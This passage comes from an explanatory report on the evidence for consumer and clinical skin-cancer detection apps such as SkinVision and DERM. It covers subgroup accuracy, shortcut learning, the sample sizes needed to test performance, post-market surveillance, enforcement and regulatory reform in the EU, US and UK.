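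If studies reported results separately for each group, anyone could recalculate the average for their own population instead of guessing, but few do. Walston and colleagues found 545 studies of radiology products on the market, and only 77 reported both the size of any group defined by age, sex or ethnicity and the product's results for that group. Only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group, and sponsorship by the manufacturer made no clear difference.

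### When the lesions and photographs differ

Sensitivity also depends on what the cancers look like:

sensitivity = sum over all kinds of photograph of (share of cancers that appear in that kind of photograph) × (share of those that the app flags)

The population determines the first term and the app determines the second. In the skin-colour example, the groups were named and the results for each were known. Here nobody has a complete list of the kinds of photograph, and the app's results on some kinds are unknown because the tests did not include them.

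SkinVision's original version is the clearest example among the apps. In Munich, it flagged 73% of the melanomas in a set of pigmented lesions (margin of error 52% to 88%). In Eindhoven, its sensitivity was 26% on a mixture of pigmented and non-pigmented lesions (12% to 43%). The ranges are wide but do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

However, the target disease had also changed. The Munich test counted only melanomas, while the Eindhoven test counted any cancer or precancer, and only three of its 35 cases were melanomas. The app flagged one of those three and about eight of the other 32. Three melanomas are too few to show whether it had become worse at finding them. According to de Carvalho and colleagues, this version was designed to look for melanoma in pigmented lesions only, so the 26% mostly describes its performance on other lesions. Real users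 do check such lesions with it, since they can't be expected to know which kind they have.

Thissen, Udrea and colleagues (2017), in *mHealth App for Risk Assessment of Pigmented and Nonpigmented Skin Lesions*, adjusted the app using 233 lesions from the Eindhoven hospital and tested it on another 108 from there. The new image analysis raised sensitivity in Eindhoven to 71%, but partly because it flagged more lesions of all kinds, which lowered specificity from 75% to 56%. On the Munich lesions, the same version reached the 88% sensitivity and 79% specificity used in the prevalence example. A buyer who read only the Munich figures would have overestimated the app's accuracy in Eindhoven.

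These problems did not require machine learning, since conventional software can also fail on cases outside its design. The app used hand-written rules until January 2018, when a learned classifier replaced them, according to De Carvalho and colleagues. The developers of the rule-based version at least knew that they had left out non-pigmented lesions, but a learned classifier can have gaps that its developers don't know about.

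A network's accuracy can depend on the type of picture it is given. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* tested a network on two pictures of each of 350 lesions, one taken through a dermatoscope, like the images it was trained on, and the other an ordinary close-up. Of the 195 lesions it should have flagged, the network missed 23 in the dermatoscope pictures and 77 in the close-ups. Among the 106 melanomas, the misses rose from 8 to 38. The patients and diseases were the same, so the type of picture must account for the difference.

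Users of apps are also much younger than the patients in the tests. Of the about 355,000 SkinVision users who had given their age by September 2018, fewer than 2% were over 70. The median age of patients in *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App* (Sangers et al.) was 71. Its results are therefore much weaker evidence for a 28-year-old, whose skin probably has different kinds of growths.

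### Equal scores can hide different models

Two models with the same score on the same test may perform differently on other people. A network has so many adjustable weights that many different settings fit the training photographs about equally well, and which one training produces depends partly on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Similarly, a system of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions, and the equations give no way to tell which one is right.

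D'Amour and colleagues trained the same classifier of everyday objects 50 times, changing only the random numbers used at the start. On ordinary test pictures, the 50 models had almost identical accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

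A repeat of the experiment used ten copies of a model that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The copies' results varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The skin experiment used ten copies of the classifier from Google's first dermatology paper. Accuracy within some skin types varied more from copy to copy than overall accuracy did, so one copy could look fairer than another even though Google had built them the same way. Much of this variation may be noise. It looked systematic only for type IV (*p* = 0.03), and with four skin types tested, there is about an 11% chance of at least one result that extreme by luck alone. The 109 cases with type V skin were too few to support a reliable conclusion. D'Amour and colleagues describe the skin results as exploratory,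 and the evidence from the retina model is stronger.

An accuracy result for a group therefore applies only to the set of weights that was tested. If a maker retrains its app with the same code and the same photographs, the overall score may stay the same while the accuracy for some groups changes. Repeating only the overall test would not reveal the change.

### Ink, rulers and other shortcuts

Some models rely on shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with a diagnosis in the training photographs but have nothing to do with the disease. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancer, so a network can learn that surgical ink means melanoma.

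*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether ink markings affect a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles with and without purple ink beside them. Without ink, the network flagged 22 of the melanomas and 17 of the harmless moles. With ink, it flagged all 23 melanomas and 58 harmless moles, so specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. When the researchers cropped the ink out, the network flagged only three harmless moles, fewer than in the unmarked pictures. This suggests that other things in the background had also caused false alarms.

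People checking their skin at home are unlikely to have surgical ink on it, so a network that relies on ink to detect melanoma may miss theirs. In this test, the network missed only one of the 23 unmarked melanomas, which shows that it did not depend on ink alone.

Rulers cause the same problem, because clinicians put them next to lesions they are worried about. *CAMEO* identifies the colour of the surrounding skin as another source of the problem. If most photographs of one disease show pale skin, a model can treat pale skin as evidence for that disease. A test set from the same source will have the same pattern, so the shortcut improves the model's score on that test.

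The colours in a picture can also have a large effect on accuracy. *From What to How* (2025) examined a melanoma classifier built on a large pretrained image model. When the researchers altered the amount of red in the pictures, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had learned to treat redness as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. Phone cameras and indoor lighting can also change how red a lesion looks, so a similar app might classify the same lesion differently with another phone or in different light.

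*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports that larger pretrained models have not solved the problem, and traces shortcuts to differences in prevalence. If a disease is more common in pictures with a certain feature, a model whose scores match the real frequencies has to give those pictures higher scores. A skin app's model that recognises dark skin, and has learned that melanoma is rare on it, will therefore give lower scores there. Those scores may be correct on average, but with a single cut-off for everybody the app will miss more of the melanomas on dark skin.

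Assessors with access to the inside of a model can look for shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that ranks thousands of visual concepts by how much they affect a model's answer. In artificial tests where a misleading feature had changed its meaning, the method identified the direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations. It did poorly on features that depended on position in the image. It also needs the model's internal calculations, which makers don't usually publish.

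### Predicting accuracy without diagnoses

Confirmed diagnoses are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to predict a model's accuracy in a new population from the photographs alone. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) explains that the problem has no definite solution if the new population can differ in any way, so researchers have to assume that something stays the same. One common assumption is that the photographs change but any given photograph would still have the same diagnosis (covariate shift). Another is that the diseases become more or less common but look the same (label shift).

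*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) estimates accuracy under covariate shift. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) has the less ambitious goal of ranking several models by how well they will do in a new hospital, and describes estimating the accuracy itself as an open problem.

Other researchers try to set an upper limit on the error instead of predicting it exactly. The usual limit is the error in the original population plus a measure of how much the population has changed. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that earlier limits included a term nobody could calculate from real data, which measured changes in the link between image and diagnosis. It proposes a limit that people can estimate.

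*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlabelled photographs cannot be enough in general. The result is about software that returns a list of plausible diagnoses, but the reasoning also applies to a skin app. Residents of two towns could send in identical sets of photographs, even though a certain kind of pink spot is always harmless in the first town and sometimes a melanoma without pigment in the second. The app would give both towns the same answers but miss more melanomas in the second. No analysis of the photographs could tell the towns apart, however many there were.

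This is a worst case, and Han and colleagues do not claim that it describes every real deployment. Lesions that look alike usually have the same diagnosis, so methods that assume this may often give good estimates. But checking the assumption requires diagnoses from the new population, which the methods were meant to avoid needing. The estimates could help a maker decide where to test next, but an assessor should not accept them in place of a test.

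Han and colleagues recommend auditing with confirmed diagnoses from the new population, and they calculate how many are needed. Suppose there are two categories, melanoma and not melanoma, and the list of possible diagnoses must include the right answer for at least 90% of the cases in each category, with 95% confidence. Their formula then requires at least 42 confirmed cases in each category. With fewer confirmed melanomas, the only way to keep the guarantee is to put melanoma on everybody's list, which would miss no melanomas but would not help identify who has one.

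### How many cancers a claim about one group needs

For a simple sensitivity figure, the usual margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about 1.96 × √[*S*(1 − *S*)/*n*], where *S* is the sensitivity and *n* is the number of cancers. Solving for *n* with a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points either way gives

*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139.

Walston and colleagues also arrive at 139 cancers, using a more refined formula. With that many, a maker can measure a realistic app that misses some cancers, while the 29 melanomas mentioned earlier are enough only if the app misses none. Halving the margin of error from 5 to 2.5 percentage points takes about four times as many cancers, or 554.

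Each group needs its own sample of 139 cancers. If a group has 1% of the cancers, a maker recruiting from the general population needs 13,900 cancers in total to get 139 from that group. That means testing about 463,000 people if 3% of them have cancer, or almost 14 million if 0.1% do.

Recruiting directly from the group is far more efficient, but suitable cancers may be scarce. Stanford's dark-skin set has 48, which would give a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way if sensitivity were 90%. Showing that an app works less well for one group requires even more cancers. A study needs about 200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

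Even very large studies can have too few cancers in their subgroups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* included 45,602 women and reported results for 29 subgroups, but 25 of those had fewer than 300 cancers. A skin app's results may also depend on the phone and the user's age. Two kinds of phone, three skin-colour groups and two age groups make 12 combinations, which would need 1,668 cancers in total.

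A small test can still set an upper limit on a bad app's sensitivity. If the Northwestern app that caught none of the 20 melanomas had sensitivity *S*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *S*)²⁰, which falls below 5% once *S* exceeds about 14%. The researchers tested ten apps, and the worst of them will look bad partly through bad luck. Allowing for that raises the limit to about 23%, which is still unacceptable.

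The result does not prove that the app never catches a melanoma, and it does not establish how the app would perform on melanomas unlike those 20. Likewise, catching 20 out of 20 would put the sensitivity above about 86% only for similar patients and photographs. A margin of error accounts for chance variation in sampling from one population, but not for differences between that population and another.

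### What a certificate would have to state

The statement "This app has a sensitivity of 87%" can be judged true or false only once the test circumstances are specified. A certificate would have to state the population, including how many cancers came from each group, and the share of lesions that were cancers. It would also have to state the phone, the exact software version, the cut-off, the margin of error, and the reference standard. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* reports a sensitivity of 41% or 83% for the same app, depending on which reference standard the researchers used.

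Sangers and colleagues' results would support a statement along these lines, once the maker had added the version number and cut-off:

In 2020, doctors at several centres tested this app on 785 lesions from 372 adults who each had at least one suspicious lesion. Half of the adults were 71 or over, and about 35% of the lesions were cancers or precancers. The app flagged 87% of the cancers and precancers (margin of error 82% to 91%), with rates of 91% on iPhones and 83% on Android phones. It cleared 70% of the other lesions (66% to 74%). There is no separate figure for dark skin.

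The maker could add a table of predictive values so that clinics and members of the public could look up how likely a high-risk result is to be right for them. At the prevalence in the study, about 61% of high-risk results would be right. If only 1% of lesions were cancers or precancers, about 3% would be.

Makers may object that no buyer would read all this and that it makes a decent product sound doubtful. A short version could go on the download page, with the rest behind a link. A young user with dark skin and an Android phone could then at least see that nobody had tested the app on enough people like them.

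## Monitoring, updates and enforcement after an app is on sale

Few makers can test an app on enough melanomas before sale, but the users of a popular app may photograph more melanomas in a year than a study could include. EU law requires makers to collect and act on evidence about a product after it goes on sale, a duty called post-market surveillance. For skin-checking apps, this evidence has a large gap because makers seldom hear about the melanomas their apps missed.

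### Duties in each class

The Medical Device Regulation requires every maker to have a surveillance plan, even for class I devices. The maker states in the plan where it will look for evidence (complaints, published studies, experience with similar products), how it will analyse what it finds, and what result would make it act. For apps, the class determines how often the maker has to write up its findings and who reads them.

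| | Class I | Class IIa | Class IIb | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular report | Surveillance report, with updates when necessary | Periodic safety update report, at least every two years | Periodic safety update report, at least every year | Periodic safety update report, at least every year |
| Outside readers | National authority, if it asks | Notified body, and the authority if it asks | Notified body, and the authority if it asks | Notified body and authority |
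| Notified body audits | None for an ordinary app | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least once a year |

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are the same for every device class. The maker must tell the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died or become seriously and unexpectedly ill, and within 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would extend the 15-day deadline to 30 days and make periodic reports less frequent.

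The post-market rules already apply to older apps still on sale under a class I declaration, although the new Rule 11 does not. Official guidance uses an app's old class to decide which periodic report its maker must write, so the maker of a class I app writes a surveillance report, which nobody outside the company is required to read.

A national authority can demand that report and the rest of the file. It can also inspect the company without warning, test the product, and order the maker to correct or withdraw it. But the authority needs a reason to use these powers on one app rather than another. Testing a mole app is also harder than testing most products, because it requires photographs of dozens of confirmed melanomas, preferably taken by users.

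### One missed melanoma

Suppose a man of 50 photographs a mole on his back. The mole is an early melanoma, but the app rates it low risk and he stops worrying. Fourteen months later the mole bleeds. His doctor refers him to a hospital, where a surgeon removes it and a pathologist finds melanoma.

The maker may have the photograph and the rating, but it doesn't have the diagnosis. The hospital that made the diagnosis has no record of the rating, because a low-risk result led to no appointment or biopsy at the time. Only the patient could connect the two. He would have to remember the result, recognise that it concerned the same mole, and suspect that the app had been wrong rather than that the mole had changed since. His doctor has no routine reason to ask which apps he used.

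If a user complains that the app missed a melanoma, the maker has to decide whether the app contributed to the harm. It can argue that the photograph was poor, that the mole was still harmless at the time, or that its advertised sensitivity of 87% meant users should expect 13 misses in every 100 melanomas. Incident reporting suits products that should not fail at all, and one miss cannot show whether a classifier is performing worse than its maker promised. The Regulation separately requires makers to report a significant rise in the frequency of problems, but a maker can't detect a rise in missed melanomas if it doesn't count them.

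Missed melanomas can go unreported at several steps, and the losses multiply. At 87% sensitivity, an app misses 130 of every 1,000 melanomas. Suppose half of the people affected later remember the app's rating, a fifth of those mention it to a doctor, and a tenth of those doctors report it. The authority would then hear of about one of the 130 cases. These shares are invented, but all of them seem generous.

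Melanomas that the app flags are much more likely to come back to the maker, because the user goes to a doctor soon afterwards and knows why. This distorts any accuracy figure that the maker calculates from users' reports. If *S* is the true sensitivity, *a* the share of flagged melanomas that users report back, and *b* the share of missed melanomas that they report back, then

apparent sensitivity = *S* × *a* / [*S* × *a* + (1 − *S*) × *b*]

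With *a* at 20% and *b* at 1%, an app that catches 90% of melanomas appears to catch 99%, and one that catches 60% appears to catch 97%. A maker that saw the 97% figure would have little reason to suspect that its app misses four melanomas in ten. The 90 melanomas that SkinVision users contributed to the Udrea study were an extreme case, because the app had rated none of them low risk.

### How a maker could count the misses

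The maker has to find out what happened to people with low-risk results. Asking a sample of them is expensive. At the lowest prevalence in the earlier example, about one low-risk result in 6,600 was wrong, so a maker would have to follow about 132,000 people to find 20 missed melanomas.

In a country with a national cancer or pathology register, it would be cheaper to match low-risk ratings to later diagnoses, with users' consent. The Dutch insurance scheme came close to this, because researchers could see from claims which app users later had care for a skin cancer or precancer, whether or not they told SkinVision. A claim does not identify the mole, so someone would still have to check whether the user had photographed the treated one. But a count of misses by app version, phone and skin type would be far more useful than complaints. Makers of professional tools such as DERM have an easier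 task, because the hospitals that use them also make the diagnoses.

An app's maker can spot some warning signs without knowing users' diagnoses. It can track the share of photographs the app rejects and the share it rates high risk, separately for each phone model and app version. If the share rated high risk halves on a new phone, something has probably gone wrong with the camera or the software. These figures can reveal a change, but they can't show whether the app worked well to begin with.

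### What surveys of the app market found

Outsiders can rarely find out how much monitoring app makers do. A task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology (EADV) searched the app stores of 44 countries in January 2024 and found 420 skin-related apps. According to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026), only 2% reported a CE mark, and researchers had studied six apps in real-world use after release.

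The 2% figure covers every kind of app, so it isn't evidence of mass law-breaking. Only 12% used AI. Many of the rest were disease guides, calculators or ways to contact a dermatologist, and plenty of those need no CE mark. The task force's second search, in May 2026, is more informative because it covered only AI apps for detecting skin cancer. It brought the total to 38, of which 17 were new, and only one of the new apps had any peer-reviewed evidence. Converted from percentages to whole apps, the results for the 38 show that 12 disclosed how far the maker had validated them, eight described including diverse skin tones in the training data, five addressed whether the app works equally well across groups and devices, and three described monitoring after release. At most seven gave users a way to report an error, which our patient would have needed to begin a complaint.

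The law does not require makers of class I devices to publish their surveillance plans, so a maker may have a good plan that the public cannot see. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that the task force asked developers for documents, but most did not reply. The figures therefore measure what the public can see and are weak evidence of how many makers comply with the law.

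Surveys elsewhere had similar results. Between April and July 2025, researchers found 34 consumer apps in Australia for preventing skin cancer, detecting it early or tracking moles. Seventeen used AI, and only four of those reported a CE mark or registration with the Australian regulator. In the United States, Wongvibulsin, Yan and colleagues searched for dermatology apps with AI features in late 2023 and found 41, none approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Munz (2024), in *Concerns About AI-Based Dermatologic Mobile Apps*, adds that 24 of the 41 gave no information about the data used for training or testing, and that ten claimed to diagnose. In the Australian surveys, the share of apps with a peer-reviewed evaluation improved from 8% in 2019 to 26% in 2025.

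Apps also disappear quickly. Only 14 of the 66 that the Australian team found in 2019 were still available in 2025, and three disappeared between April and July of that year. One app, Scanoma, dropped its AI analysis in 2024 and now only passes pictures to dermatologists. Of the 16 apps eligible for the Northwestern test, six had gone by April 2026. Some of this turnover may be due to effective regulation, and some is probably due to companies running out of money. When someone discovers a melanoma that an app missed, there may no longer be an app to correct or a company to complain to.

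Star ratings cannot replace post-market surveillance. In 2025, the skin-checking apps with reviews in Apple's store averaged 4.2 stars out of five. But a user who is told that a mole is low risk has good reason to be pleased, and can leave a review years before finding out that the answer was wrong.

### Enforcement without a missed melanoma

The best-known enforcement cases came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising. In February 2015 it announced action against sellers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, which rated the melanoma risk of a photographed mole as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that the sellers lacked adequate evidence for their claims. MelApp's seller agreed to pay $17,963, and some of Mole Detective's marketers agreed to pay $3,930. The settlements barred them from claiming that an app could detect melanoma unless they had tested it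 on people. That August, a court issued an order against the remaining Mole Detective sellers.

The sums were trivial, but the legal route has an advantage because American advertising law requires a company to have evidence for a health claim before making it. The FTC could therefore act on the lack of evidence, without finding a single patient whose melanoma the apps had missed. This is useful for skin-checking apps, whose worst failures rarely come to light. Some evaluations had been published, but Freeman and colleagues describe those of apps since withdrawn over "deceptive claims" as particularly small, with highly variable results.

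One of the five commissioners, Maureen Ohlhausen, dissented because she thought the FTC was demanding too much proof and might discourage useful health apps. Her concern is fair for an app that stores dated pictures of moles, but much weaker for one that tells people which moles they can ignore. A bigger limitation of advertising enforcement is that a seller can avoid a case by promising less without changing the software.

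In Britain, Rubeta Matin, a co-author of the 2020 *BMJ* review, argued in 2021 that CE marking did not adequately protect the public from these apps because so many were self-certified (as summarised in *Recent Advances in AI-Driven Mobile Health Enhancing Healthcare*). Britain had by then left the EU and did not adopt Rule 11. Its classification rules still come from the 1993 directive, so an app that assesses photographs of moles can be in class I there. New British rules on post-market surveillance took effect in June 2025, but they also depend heavily on makers hearing about incidents.

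Pressure from outside government has had some effect. Eighteen apps left the market after investigations by either the FTC or the British Association of Dermatologists, a professional body with no legal power over apps.

### What app stores check

Apple and Google could make a bad app unavailable to most phone users within hours. Apple warns developers that medical apps may get closer scrutiny, requires them to disclose the data and methods behind accuracy claims for health measurements, and asks for a link to any regulatory clearance. Google bans misleading health functions and makes developers declare the health features in their apps. Neither company's published rules require a test on patients or results by skin type.

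EU law doesn't require app stores to test how well an app's classifier works. A store that counts as a distributor has to check that a device has a CE mark and a declaration of conformity. A store that only hosts other companies' apps has lighter duties under the Digital Services Act, such as verifying who the trader is and acting on notices about illegal products. Both sets of duties concern paperwork, which a self-declared app with a weak classifier can have in order.

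App stores could still do more. They know which version each user has installed, so they could warn every user. They could also refuse to list a mole-rating app unless it states its risk class and links to its declaration. Adding this information would take an honest maker about ten minutes.

### When a repair counts against the maker

An update with new model weights makes the app a different test, even if its name and intended purpose stay the same. The new version may catch more cancers, as SkinVision's revised version did, or it may do worse for one group while the overall score barely changes. Someone should therefore check each new version before release.

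Who checks a change to an app depends on the app's legal status. The maker of a certified device needs its notified body's approval for important changes. The maker of a new class I device checks the change itself and updates its own file. The maker of an older self-declared app has to avoid significant changes until the transition ends. Guidance from the national authorities lists algorithm changes as an example of significant software changes, and bug fixes and security updates as examples of minor ones.

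A maker might discover in 2026 that its older app misses too many melanomas on dark skin. Retraining the classifier would change the part of the app that produces the rating, so the app would probably lose its transitional status. The maker would then have to withdraw it until a notified body had certified the new version.

A maker can get round this in two ways. First, the guidance doesn't treat a change as significant if it is part of a corrective action that the national authority has assessed and accepted. To use this exception, the maker has to tell the authority that the app on sale is unsafe for some of its users, which few companies will want to do. Second, the maker can narrow the intended purpose to lighter skin, which the guidance also doesn't treat as significant. This is honest and may prevent some false reassurance, but it makes excluding people with dark skin the easiest lawful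 way to fix an app that works badly for them.

Once a maker knows its app is dangerous, the law requires it to correct the app, whatever the device's class. But a maker that has never measured accuracy on dark skin doesn't know whether the app is dangerous for people with dark skin, and the transition rule gives it another reason not to find out.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because without it a company could keep replacing its software until 2028 and sell each new product under a declaration it signed before May 2021.

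### Plans that approve changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lists future software changes and the tests for each. A reviewer approves the plan in advance so that the changes need no new review. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans, and two years later the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI software. Under the guidance, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use.

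To make its app work better on dark skin, a maker might plan to add biopsied lesions on skin types V and VI to the training data. It could commit to releasing the retrained version only if it flags at least 125 of 139 confirmed cancers on those skin types and does no worse than the current version on lighter skin. Users would get the update at once if it passed; otherwise they would keep the old version while the maker either tried again or applied for a normal review.

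Such a plan is better than reviewing every update afresh or reviewing none. But the maker still needs the 139 cancers for testing, and these are hard to find on dark skin. The maker must also avoid testing repeatedly on the same set. If it tried 20 versions that each had a true sensitivity of 90% and made independent errors, the best would probably score 94% or 95% on 139 cancers by luck alone. A reviewer should therefore ask how many attempts the plan allows and who holds the test photographs.

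The European Commission's proposal would bring these plans into device law. A maker and its notified body would agree on the plan, and changes within it would need no further approval. Similarly, under the AI Act, when a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't trigger a new assessment.

Both the American and the proposed European plans start with an outside review. None of the 41 apps in Wongvibulsin and colleagues' survey had been through the FDA, so none could have had an approved plan. A self-declared class I app in Europe has no notified body to agree one with. Change control in advance is therefore available only to consumer skin apps that pass an outside review, which most have so far avoided.

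### The British proposal for learner plates

Britain is considering a more ambitious approach. On 10 September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published 44 recommendations. Their central idea is that a single assessment before sale is not enough for products that change and perform differently in different places.

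MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the proposed staged authorisation to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new AI model would first be used under close supervision and tight restrictions. It would get fuller authorisation only after showing that it was safe and worked well in practice, and monitoring would continue for as long as it was in use. The Commission also wants the public to be able to look up safety information on individual AI devices, including incidents, and wants the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers.

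HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes several recommendations that bear directly on skin apps. The Commission found that makers put many AI devices in class I themselves, which leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood. It thinks some of these devices may need more oversight than self-registration before anyone uses them. It also recommends regular performance reports, a way for makers to report declining performance, fines for makers that break the law, and a way to authorise changes in advance.

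The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people. Its call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Of these respondents, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance. In separate workshops with 78 members of the public, accuracy was the top priority, and participants wanted no group to get worse care because of AI.

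These responses are good evidence that people want closer monitoring, but not that staged authorisation catches bad devices. People who answer a call for evidence are also rarely a representative sample. One of the more concrete supporting statements came from Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, who said that the performance of AI systems can change once they are in routine use. His company monitors AI in NHS hospitals every day, so he is well placed to know, but he also has a commercial interest in closer monitoring.

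The scheme relies on supervising early use, so it fits hospital software much better than a phone app. The Commission suggests that early deployments could run through healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI, and those providers would see the patients, the biopsies and the later diagnoses. Someone checking a mole at home has no such provider. A mole app could still have a supervised early stage if it was released first through general practices or an insurer that followed up low-risk results as well as high-risk ones. Without that follow-up, the public incident record would mislead people, because an app with no reported incidents might be excellent or might have users who never learned that its results were wrong.

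MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) confirms that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. The MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, and Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) says a full timetable will follow by spring 2027. The agency also opened the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory methods with developers. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) says this phase focuses on monitoring devices after deployment. A consultation on which AI products count as medical devices, and in which class, is due to begin in 2027. Until the classification rules change, a company can still put a mole-checking app on sale in Great Britain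 on the basis of its own declaration.

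## What independent review before sale adds

Skin Analytics, a London company, also once relied on its own declaration. Its skin-cancer software, DERM, was in class I when NHS hospitals began using it in 2020. An outside body first examined it in 2022, and it is now certified in class III, the highest class. DermaSensor, a handheld scanner for family doctors, passed a review by the American regulator in 2024. Both products have much better evidence than most consumer apps, but independent review is only part of the reason.

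### DERM in NHS hospitals

A family doctor refers patients to a hospital's urgent skin-cancer service, where trained staff photograph the lesion with a phone and a dermatoscope lens. DERM then labels the lesion as a cancer, a precancer, an atypical mole or harmless, using the most dangerous label that seems plausible. Patients whose lesions are all labelled harmless can leave the urgent service, and a dermatologist looks at the other cases.

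*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers 8,571 lesions from two NHS trusts (hospital groups). Some of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics, which updated the software partway through the study, in April 2022. The old version recognised 165 of 173 melanomas, and the new one all 76 after the update. In Birmingham, the share of harmless lesions that DERM cleared rose from 49% to 73%. However, its sensitivity for everything that ought to be referred, including precancers and atypical moles, fell from 93% to 87%.

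*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all company employees, presents the company's latest monitoring data, which cover 150,854 patients up to November 2025. DERM caught 96.9% of 1,889 melanomas, missing about 59, and about 98% of the other two main skin cancers. It cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists judged harmless by eye, but only 23.7% of those that seemed suspicious enough to biopsy and proved harmless. SkinVision's specificity also depended heavily on which harmless lesions researchers counted.

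*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, by Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), none of whom were company employees, covers the first three months of DERM's use at a hospital in Salford. Among lesions with biopsy results, DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 21%, compared with 88.5% and 61% for the dermatologists' first-choice diagnosis. Human reviewers checked 311 lesions that DERM would have discharged and found that four were cancers, or about one in 78. The company's figure is one in 200. With only four cancers, the difference may be due to chance, but most of the 311 lesions were not biopsied, so there may have been more cancers.

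The company's publicity is less precise than its data. Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system* advertised 99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, a white paper written for NHS England gave those figures for melanoma only. Both figures are also the percentage of "harmless" results that were correct, which is high wherever a disease is rare. In the company's own monitoring data, a program that called every lesion harmless would be right about melanoma 97.9% of the time.

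### Who asked about dark skin

NICE advises the NHS on treatments and devices. Its draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) called for more research before hospitals used DERM. The final version, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while they and the company collect more evidence. NICE noted that two comparative studies had not tested whether DERM was equivalent to doctors, and that in one of them a single dermatologist had diagnosed all the lesions without biopsies.

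One of those studies had no patients with black skin, and in the other they made up 1% of patients. The company's later data showed no missed cancers on skin types V and VI, but NICE considered the numbers too small. Thomas and colleagues' paper, for example, had final diagnoses for only 94 lesions on these skin types. These included one basal cell carcinoma and one very early squamous cell cancer, but no melanomas.

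The same 94 lesions give some reason to worry about false alarms. DERM cleared 39 of the 88 harmless ones, or 44%. If skin type made no difference, the expected figure would be about 65%, given the mix of hospitals and software versions. Thomas and colleagues do not make this comparison, and the lesions may have differed in other ways, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* nevertheless describes DERM's performance on black and brown skin as similar to its performance in the wider population.

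Both NICE and NHS England want a health professional to check DERM's results for everyone with black or brown skin while evidence is collected. DERM's stated purpose covers adults in general, and its certificate lets it work without a doctor. So the most specific protection for people with dark skin came from the health service that buys the software, after certification. DERM also does not assess palms, soles or nails, where melanoma on dark skin is more common. Patients with lesions there go to a dermatologist instead, which is safer for them, but DERM's results therefore provide no evidence about melanomas in those places.

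### A wider rollout and a new version

In October 2026 Skin Analytics announced that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England would start using DERM to discharge patients without a dermatologist. Stanciuc reports that the company expects this to free about 27,000 appointments a year. If each freed appointment represents one discharged patient, and the company's monitoring figures hold, about 135 of the patients discharged each year would have a skin cancer, including about 27 with melanoma. Dermatologists would have missed some of those cancers too, and the freed appointments could help other people get diagnosed sooner. These estimates should be checked against cancer registers, and the three-year rollout is long enough to do that.

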